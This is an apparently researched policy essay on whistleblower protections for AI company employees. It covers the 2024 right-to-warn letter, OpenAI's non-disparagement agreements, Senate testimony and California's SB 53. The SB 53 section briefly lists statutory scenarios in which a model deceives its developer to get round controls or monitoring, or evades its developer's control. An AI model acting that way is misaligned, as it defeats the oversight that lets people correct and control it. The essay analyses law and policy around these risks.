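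The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, or how long an employee must wait. Two weeks might be reasonable for an investigation, but far too long if the company plans to release the model within days. The third principle protects trade secrets, while the fourth refers to confidential information in general, which by Saunders' definition includes trade secrets. A company and an employee could easily disagree about whether the fourth principle ever permits an employee to publish a trade secret.

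The fourth principle also went beyond what legislators have usually been willing to grant. Bullock and Arnold expect that even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that grew partly out of this controversy, would not protect disclosures to the press.

### What each camp could find in the letter

Present-harm advocates could endorse much of the letter's wording. The first harm the letter lists is existing inequality, and the phrase "risk-related concerns" sets no minimum number of victims. Saunders defines such a concern as an argument that a system "is causing now or could cause harm in the future". By that definition, an engineer who found that a chatbot gave Black patients worse medical advice would have the same rights as the researcher with the pathogen results. The signatories also wrote, "We are not the first to encounter or speak about these issues", and referred to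 past retaliation in the industry, but they did not name Timnit Gebru, Frances Haugen or any other earlier critic.

Other passages suit catastrophic-risk advocates better. The complaint about unregulated risks applies less to bias in hiring or lending, much of which is already illegal. The signatories addressed "advanced AI companies", so their principles would not cover a small firm selling a crude but harmful CV-screening tool. The signatories also asked for less than AI Now had. Their principles protect current and former employees who speak about risks, but include no right to refuse work on ethical grounds and no protection for workers who organise. The principles would also do little for content moderators who work for outside contractors.

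### Reactions

Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its Ethical AI team in 2021, welcomed the letter. She said in Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders' latest open letter is a warning against AI* that she was tired of open letters and had declined to sign some she agreed with. But she thought this one was about something vital, accountability inside the companies, and was not "particularly wishy-washy". She placed it in a tradition of technology workers dealing with employers who have more power than they do. Her view may not have been typical of AI ethics researchers.

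Kokotajlo later objected to corporate control over what the public could read, as Gebru had in her dispute with Google, though the two were worried about different harms. Fortune (2024) reported that he described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish.

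Russell, who had endorsed the letter, called it "quite brave and effective". Casey Newton of Platformer was sympathetic but complained that people who sign such letters seldom connect their general fears to their companies' products and decisions. He accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the omission. He expected readers who already feared AI to feel vindicated and sceptics to see another dire warning without evidence.

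Newton found only one specific allegation from Kokotajlo in the accompanying *New York Times* article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later admitted using an early version in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024). So the allegation was largely correct, and it concerned an internal review that outsiders would have struggled to check.

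That same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, gave a more detailed account of retaliation. He said he had written a memo about the company's poor cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later fired him for leaking information that he said was not secret. Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, thought the story looked bad for the company but warned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side. If his account is accurate, it supports the demand in the second principle for channels outside the company, because he was reprimanded for going to OpenAI's own board.

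OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee it had set up in late May. Google did not respond to journalists' requests for comment. Hilton credited OpenAI with dropping the non-disparagement terms, but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

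Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones. In October OpenAI published its policy on how staff can raise concerns. The policy prohibits retaliation, but AIWI has questioned whether that promise is legally binding.

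### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A July 1 letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, asked the agency to enforce its rules against nondisclosure agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News (*OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

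The whistleblowers made four allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret, even though the agreements broke securities rules.
- Staff had to give up payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

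None of these allegations required proof that an AI model was dangerous, because the contracts themselves could be illegal if they discouraged people from going to the SEC. Like Haugen's lawyers, the whistleblowers relied on securities law, which would not help an engineer whose company had been honest with investors about a dangerous model.

The whistleblowers still presented the complaint as a matter of AI safety, citing "potential risks posed by the irresponsible deployment of AI" as a reason to investigate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They also wanted enforcement, even if OpenAI was already changing its contracts, to keep other AI companies from imposing a "code of silence". AIWI knows of no public action by the SEC in response.

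Five senators wrote to Altman on July 22. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company had introduced its anonymous hotline in March. Its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and stated that staff could report to any government agency. Kwon also said OpenAI had cancelled the non-disparagement terms and had notified people in May and again in July. Grassley (2024), the Iowa senator who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked for copies of the revised agreements in a separate letter in August.

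On August 8 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked for evidence that these measures worked, including how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed a disclosure that an employee's contract forbade. Without an answer to that last question, an employee with a serious concern could not safely rely on the handbook.

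Warren and Trahan also connected whistleblowing to Altman's personal investments. When OpenAI agreed to use Reddit's content for training, they wrote, Reddit's share price rose and Altman's stake gained $69 million. They feared such interests might encourage him to release products quickly despite safety concerns. People in either camp could share this worry, since it does not depend on a view about human extinction.

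Their letter wrongly described the signatories of the June appeal as stating that they had "lost confidence" in OpenAI. Those words are not in the appeal, but they resemble Kokotajlo's own explanation of why he resigned.

Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI staff seemed to have raised safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. After the company released GPT-4o in May 2024, for example, one former employee described its safety work as "rushed and not very solid." A late warning can still help present-harm advocates, because a company can correct a biased product or compensate the people it hurt. But catastrophic-risk advocates need the warning before release, when the evidence is usually confidential.

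## The argument for a shared protection, and who has backed it

On September 17, 2024, people from both camps asked for whistleblower protection at the same Senate hearing, chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The witnesses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), were Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris. Toner had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, and Saunders had signed the right-to-warn letter. Mitchell had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, and Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

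When Blumenthal asked about whistleblowers, Saunders and Mitchell wanted much the same things, though they had different worries about AI. Saunders saw at least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). Mitchell had worked for years on biased data and on the consent of the people the data came from, and she said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence.

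Saunders said employees need to know whom they can talk to in government, and that this person must understand the problem and be able to act on it. He also wanted the law to cover a "suspected harm or risk imposed on society" as well as suspected law-breaking. Mitchell said she had to teach herself when a disclosure counted as whistleblowing and when it would breach her nondisclosure agreement. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question, and she suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff. She added that someone who speaks up may lose their job and then have no money for a lawyer.

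Toner added that when a practice is worrying but legal, an employee has to guess whether it is "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC's whistleblower rules to apply.

Harris worked on bias, deepfakes and harm to children. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had invited him to conferences full of people trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and Harris found "almost no disagreement" with them about policy. The policies he listed were liability, licensing, registration and labels for AI-generated content. His testimony is therefore good evidence that the two camps can agree on policy, but weak evidence that they agree on whistleblower protections.

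All four witnesses had left large technology companies and become critics of the industry, so they were likelier than most people to want this protection. Their agreement still needs an argument behind it. People who want one law to serve both camps can make four claims:

- Insiders at AI companies hold information that outsiders cannot get.
- Companies can silence those insiders.
- A law can protect their reports without deciding which harms matter most.
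- Such a law costs less than licensing AI developers or making them liable for harm.

Three of these claims hold up fairly well. The claim about not ranking harms is true of whistleblower protection in general, but not of every whistleblower law.

### What only insiders know

Most of what the public learns about how companies build AI models comes from the companies themselves. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for steps to reduce risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models in use. This is a problem for both camps, because a group that fights discrimination may need to know what data a company used, and a biosecurity researcher may need to know which safeguards failed.

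Even skilled outsiders can't learn some facts about an AI company by testing its products. For example, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Outsiders do find many harms, though. Bommasani and colleagues say citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify them. At the hearing, Blumenthal cited a December 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found thousands of known images of child sexual abuse in data used to train AI. But the researchers could examine that data because it was public, and many companies keep theirs secret.

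Governments could also get information without whistleblowers by requiring companies to report it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) recommends reporting requirements and independent audits alongside whistleblower protection.

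These measures would reduce the need for whistleblowers, but they depend on companies being honest. Suppose a law requires a company to publish its safety tests, and the company publishes nine but leaves out a tenth, which its model failed. A reader of the nine results would not notice anything missing, but the engineer who ran the tenth test would. Because leaving out the test would break the law, even a whistleblower standard that covers only legal violations would protect her disclosure.

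### How companies silence staff, and what they want to keep secret

OpenAI's exit agreements showed that a company can use contracts and equity to keep people quiet. Mitchell and Harris described another kind of pressure. They said that staff who work on safety or ethics struggle to get promoted because they cannot prove that a disaster they prevented would otherwise have happened, so they seldom become senior enough to change how the company works. A ban on retaliation would barely affect this problem, because these employees may never have made a report for the company to punish. Whistleblower law deals only with cruder methods, such as dismissal and threatening contracts, but these do enough damage to justify a law.

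Employers reply that they have good reasons for secrecy. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told state legislators that the whistleblower rules in SB 53 needed more safeguards against abuse, to protect developers' "trade secrets, intellectual property, and reputation", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it then stood. The draft protected only certain people, including those who worked on catastrophic risk, but the trade groups thought this could still cover anyone involved in safety testing.

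Their worry is reasonable. An employee might send a regulator a company's entire code when two pages of test results would have been enough.

Legislators can reduce this risk by limiting who may receive a protected disclosure. The July draft covered reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers or competitors. The committee's amendments also exempted employees' reports from California's public-records law. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can disclose sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

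The concern about reputation is weaker. If a report is true, the company's own conduct has caused the damage.

### False alarms

A false report can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told California legislators that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk was vague and left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". It feared that companies could face investigations because of what someone assumed a model might do.

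This objection is harder to dismiss for AI than for food safety, where an inspector can measure the temperature of a refrigerator. Toner told the Senate that there were no agreed scientific methods for comparing the abilities of AI models or assessing their risks, and that experts disagreed wildly about what to expect. Researchers have learned more since 2024, but two competent engineers can still look at the same test and reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is safe to release, and both beliefs might be reasonable even though one is wrong.

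The case for protecting both engineers is that a mistaken report to a regulator usually does limited harm. It takes up investigators' time and the company may have to pay lawyers, but a whistleblower law does not force the company to withdraw a product just because an employee complains. The reasonable-belief test already excludes rumours, and an employee who waited for certainty about a catastrophic risk might speak too late. Confidential channels limit the harm further, because a false alarm that only an investigator hears does far less damage than one in a newspaper.

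### Whether the law can avoid ranking harms

A law against retaliation can forbid companies to fire an engineer for reporting a biased lending model or one that helps someone make a pathogen, without lawmakers having to decide which is worse. Toner described whistleblower protection as one of several "basic building blocks" that would help with present problems and with more advanced AI.

But legislators have to specify which reports they protect, and that can mean ranking harms. SB 53 uses a catastrophic threshold. In the July draft, its AI-specific danger standard applied only if a developer's activities might contribute to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The committee proposed lowering the casualty threshold to 50. Under either version, the standard would not have covered an engineer's report that a chatbot's medical advice was likely to kill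 30 people.

A general danger standard, such as New York's, treats the two camps more equally because it has no minimum number of victims, but it still favours reports of physical harm. A face-recognition system that wrongly flags Black shoppers as thieves may humiliate them without clearly endangering public health or safety. The most neutral solution would protect reports of any serious harm to the public, including discrimination, but employers would have more reason to complain that they could not tell what the law covered.

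So the two camps can support whistleblower protections without agreeing on which harms are worst, but they still have to address that question when they draft the protections.

### What protection costs

A licensing system needs an agency to examine companies and approve their products. Harris told senators that licensing, registration and liability would be very expensive for California to enforce, especially while the state had a budget deficit. A ban on retaliation needs no approval process, and courts get involved only when an employee says a company has broken it.

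SB 1047, an earlier California bill, shows the difference. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut their models down and pay for outside audits. It would also have created a new state board, and a first offence could have cost a company up to 10 percent of what it spent on computing power to train the model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The veto blocked the bill's whistleblower protections too, although he objected mainly to how it regulated large models.

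Bommasani and colleagues note that covering contractors and other third parties would improve accountability but might require companies to create additional reporting channels and legal arrangements. The California trade groups objected to SB 53 calling contractors "employees", arguing that this might later cause confusion about their status, and suggested "covered person" instead. That change would be easy to make and would not remove any contractor's protection.

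A more serious objection is that whistleblower protection may be easy to support because it achieves little. Even if an employee can safely report a dangerous model, the agency that receives the report may have no expert to assess it and no power to delay the release. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a similar worry about "transparency washing", in which companies disclose more but nothing else changes.

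Toner and Saunders both wanted other rules alongside whistleblower protection. Saunders wanted third-party testing and an independent oversight body. Toner wanted audits, more technical expertise in government and clearer rules on liability. She counted the liability rules among her "light-touch" measures, so she would contrast them with whistleblower protection less sharply than those who make the argument from cost.

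The official Saunders wanted employees to be able to call would also cost money. A ban on retaliation is cheap, but a system that can act on the reports is more expensive. Mitchell told senators that large technology companies were offering million-dollar pay packages, which makes it hard for the government to hire people who know as much as those it is supposed to oversee.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

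Mitchell and Saunders reached what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same rule or decision without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. Sunstein used the idea to explain how judges and citizens with very different values can still settle cases and make laws together.

The two AI camps can support the same whistleblower protections for different reasons, but a law with a high threshold of harm could satisfy one camp and give the other nothing. Similarly, two neighbours might both petition for a lower speed limit, one because her children walk to school and the other because traffic noise makes it hard to sleep. They don't have to agree on whether safety or sleep matters more, but if the council lowers the limit only during school hours, only the parent gets what she wanted.

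In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo reached an agreement of this kind with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who opposed SB 1047. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they wrote that they still disagreed about the bill's merits but thought its whistleblower protections had "ended up reasonably close to the ideal", particularly for employees who reported law-breaking or extreme risks. They proposed using those protections as a starting point.

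Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted frontier developers to disclose major new capabilities, the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their reasons for believing the models are safe. They argued that if the public doesn't know what companies are building, it might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it needs to. A sceptic of regulation and someone who fears catastrophe can therefore both conclude that insiders should be free to speak, the first to prevent bad laws and the second to prevent inaction.

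Their article is evidence of agreement between people who want more AI regulation and people who want less. It does not show that advocates on present harms and advocates on catastrophic risk agree, because Ball did not write as an advocate on present harms, and the article recommends protecting reports of "extreme risks" rather than of discrimination or labour abuse.

### Who signed

Lists of supporters better show how broad the agreement is. Twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in 2025 to support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would cover reports of any substantial and specific danger as well as violations of the law. Cassidy chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published the groups' names and parts of the letter.

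The groups gave examples from both camps, including engineers who had exposed the release of powerful models without proper safeguards and former staff who had revealed data on harm to young people online. The descriptions fit Shane Jones and Frances Haugen, though the published passages name neither. The groups said such disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal", which is the main argument for a danger standard.

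The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists 40 supporters, but Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, appears under three names, so there are 38 distinct supporters. The table sorts both sets of groups by their main field of work, although some could go in more than one row.

| Main field | Signed the letter to Cassidy (22) | Supported SB 53 in July 2025 (38) |
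|---|---|---|
| AI safety and frontier AI policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project | AI Futures Project, AI Lab Watch, Apart Research, Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Center for AI Policy, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Encode, Existential Risk Observatory, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, Secure AI Project, The Midas Project |
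| Support for whistleblowers | Government Accountability Project, National Whistleblower Center, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network | The Signals Network |
| Children and young people | Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us Coalition, Young People's Alliance | Center for Youth and AI, Children's Advocacy Institute, Common Sense Media |
| Labour | National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA | District Council of Iron Workers, SEIU California |
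| Consumers, privacy and technology accountability | Center for Democracy & Technology, Center for Humane Technology, Demand Progress, National Consumers League, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Economic Security California Action, Oakland Privacy, Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action |
| Other or hard to classify | CoFund, National Decency Coalition, NoSo November | AI for Animals, AI Policy Tracker, All Girls Allowed, Depict.ai, Earningsstream, Elicit, Eon Systems, Frontlines Foundation, Indivisible California StateStrong, Momentum, Secure AI Future, The Brandes Lab at NYU, Trevi Digital Assets Fund, University of California |

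Both lists include groups from each camp. An organisation that studies existential risk and a union of ironworkers both supported California's SB 53, for example. But groups focused on AI safety and frontier AI policy made up about a third of SB 53's supporters and only three of the 22 groups that signed the letter to Cassidy. One possible explanation is that a catastrophic threshold appeals mainly to people who worry about catastrophe, while a wider danger standard also attracts consumer and labour groups.

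The comparison is rough, because SB 53 covered much more than whistleblowing. It required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it began work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The draft gave labour organisations three seats on the body that would plan CalCompute, and it proposed placing the cluster at the University of California if possible. SEIU California and the university therefore had reasons besides whistleblower protection to support the bill. The letter to Cassidy is better evidence of support for whistleblower protection, because it backed a bill devoted to that subject.

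Two business groups, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Insights Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. In the arguments the committee quotes, none of the six groups rejects whistleblower protection in principle. Their complaints are about vague definitions, safeguards for secrets and the number of people covered. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to none.

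The main gap in support is among civil-rights organisations. The NAACP, the ACLU and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights are on neither list of supporters, and they are not among SB 53's opponents either. The supporter most like them is probably the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil liberties online.

Their absence does not mean they opposed the protections, and the ACLU had already condemned retaliation against technology workers. The lists don't show whether they stayed silent, supported the idea elsewhere or worked on other bills. California legislators were considering several others that year, including three on AI audits. These organisations may also have had less to gain, since existing law already protects many reports of discrimination and SB 53's danger standard would not have covered a biased hiring tool. According to these lists, the present-harm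 advocates who joined the coalition came mostly from child-safety, labour, consumer and privacy groups, and the organisations with the longest record of fighting discrimination had not signed.

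## California's law: danger reports protected above a catastrophic threshold

Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, any employee of a frontier developer may report that the company has broken the act. Only staff who deal with the most serious safety incidents may report a danger that involves no violation of law, and only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Governor Newsom signed the act on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

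A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. One with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, though others have probably crossed the computing threshold since. The act does not cover a small firm that sells biased hiring software.

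### Reports that a company has broken the act

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. The act does not itself set safety standards for AI models. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and in good faith.

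Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects reports of illegal conduct, so it now covers reports that a company has broken any of these rules. LawAI considers this the act's major success. An employee who knows that the company has lied about a safety test can report the lie to the authorities, but the act does not protect telling the public.

Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in their June 2025 report for the governor that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any law. The new duties also make this illegal for large frontier developers. Suppose a company's framework promises outside testing of any model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and executives skip the testing to beat a competitor. An accountant who discovers this from a cancelled invoice can report it to the attorney general, even though the accountant doesn't work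 on safety.

This helps less if the framework is vague, because a company that promises only to "consider" outside testing can skip it without breaking the act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

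### Reports of a danger that breaks no law

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code adds a danger standard, but only for "covered employees". These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text on FindLaw. The statute lists four such incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
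- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The scope of this definition is unclear. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading could include only the safety team members who handle catastrophic risk. Before reporting a danger, an engineer would have to guess whether a court would read the definition to include her.

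A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

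The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The act's threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though summaries often mention only the 50 deaths. It is based on how bad the outcome could be, not how likely it is. A model with a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people might qualify, if a court agreed that 1 percent is a "material" risk. A model almost certain to kill 40 people would not, although its expected death toll is about four times as high.

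The words "single incident" exclude more cases. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. No single incident would pass the threshold, so this section might not protect a covered employee who reports the danger.

The list of things the model must do matters as much as the number of victims. LawAI reads the list as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs, whatever the scale. That could rule out Bullock and Arnold's case of a user who makes a model carry out cyberattacks. The employee could report the company if it had lied about its test results, but if it had told the truth and released the model anyway, the employee would have to argue that the attacks would run without meaningful human oversight.

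The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If an employee reports that a model gives instructions for making a pathogen, the company might argue that every step is already in published papers. The employee could reply that steps spread across many papers are not "substantially similar" to a complete set of instructions. The act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

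The remaining exclusion covers lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that such activity can still be deadly, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. An employee who thought a lawful military use of a model would endanger thousands of people could not rely on the danger standard.

The act does, however, protect warnings before anyone is hurt. A December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press listed it as giving no protection before harm occurs, but this confuses two definitions. Most of the act's critical safety incidents require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered. Those employees may report a danger even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

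### Where a report can go

Covered employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They do not have to try to resolve the matter inside the company before going outside it. LawAI and Luskin both doubt that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The act does not protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency.

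The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not on the list of recipients for reports of dangers that break no law. Employees can still tell it about violations, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency.

Covered employees may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, existing law requires officials to keep the identities of callers and their employers confidential during the initial review. LawAI's complaint that channels outside the company have no confidentiality requirements is therefore not quite right, though callers have less assurance of confidentiality after that review.

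Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously, under rules that make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but not with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

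SB 53 requires only that a company's reporting process reach its own leaders, while the process proposed in the 2024 right-to-warn letter would also have reached regulators and an independent organisation. The process must be "reasonable", but the act doesn't explain what that means. LawAI worries that a company could have its own lawyers run the process, though their duty is to the company. It also notes that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to find out who made a report.

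Another risk for employees is that using the internal process requires only a good-faith belief, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Suppose a covered employee honestly misreads a test result and reports it anonymously, but the company identifies her and fires her. If a court found her mistake unreasonable, she would have no claim under section 1107.1, even though she had used the process properly.

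Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice or by writing to them every year. They may not use contracts to prevent the disclosures that section 1107.1 or section 1102.5 protects. But neither section clearly forbids a contract that only bans public criticism, and banning such criticism was a central purpose of OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements.

### What happens if the company retaliates

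An employee who sues must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. For example, if an evaluator loses her job three weeks after calling the attorney general and the company says she was part of a round of layoffs, it would need strong proof, such as a layoff list from before the call that includes her name.

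She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. According to the text on FindLaw, she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether refusing the order would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A temporary order could matter more than the final judgment to someone who cannot afford years without a salary. If she wins, the court may also order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

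SB 53 kept California's small fixed penalty for whistleblower retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. By contrast, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for breaking the act's transparency rules.

A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but experts disagree about how much the act helps employees who sue. LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages under the Labor Code. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects companies to litigate over what it allows. She also notes that the act permits arbitration agreements, which can send a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An employee may have a separate claim for wrongful dismissal under California's public-policy exception, and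 Luskin thinks that claim could be easier to win.

### How the text narrowed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let employees report violations to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it would also have covered contractors, advisers and board members, and protected them when they identified a risk of any "serious harm". That phrase makes the bill sound broader than it was. SB 1047 was about "critical harms", and Ball and Kokotajlo, who admired its whistleblower rules, described them as covering extreme risks.

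Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with a narrower bill, SB 53. The version that a state Senate panel approved in March 2025 combined whistleblower protections with a public computing platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025).

In the report they published that June, the governor's experts, Bommasani and colleagues, wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting more than reports of law-breaking. They pointed to cybersecurity, where "good faith" reports are protected, and saw accountability benefits in covering contractors and third parties. The San Francisco Public Press describes all this as a firm recommendation, but the experts were more cautious.

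Wiener then added the transparency rules and widened the bill. The July 8 draft let any employee of a large developer report a catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety evaluators from warning the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself. As the Assembly committee summarised it, though, the evaluator clause did not forbid retaliation, so a developer might still have given its next contract to a less critical firm.

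According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill still covered contractors on September 2, and its casualty threshold had fallen to 50. Three days later, amendments removed contractors and limited the danger standard to covered employees.

| Version | Who could report a lawful danger | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | "Critical harm" |
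| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | All employees of large developers, and outside safety evaluators | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, September 2, 2025 | Employees and contractors of large developers | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as signed | Covered employees of frontier developers | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |

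The signed act has a lower casualty threshold than the July draft, but other changes in wording narrowed it. Under the July draft, the harm could come from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. A model that could "assist in a cyberattack" was enough, so the draft would have fitted Bullock and Arnold's example much better. Employees had only to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk, and did not also have to show a "specific and substantial" danger.

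One change broadened the protections. The September 2 version applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, but the signed law bans retaliation by every frontier developer. Smaller companies are exempt only from running the anonymous reporting process.

The Senate approved the bill 29 to 8 in its final vote on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). No senator had voted against the earlier version.

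### Who asked for the changes

The public record does not show who asked Wiener to remove contractors or to create the "covered employee" category. The San Francisco Public Press requested legislative records and received letters to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson declined to say who had been involved.

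The best evidence comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill. Gandhi told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic and public-relations harm if insiders revealed proprietary information. Wiener's staff also acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group whose members include AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". None of this shows that TechNet or Anthropic proposed the narrower wording. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the provisions and did not ask to narrow them.

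The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet still had objections after the September 5 amendments. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the trade groups opposed a special whistleblower rule for one industry. They preferred to protect only reports of illegal acts, so that employers and employees would know what the law covered.

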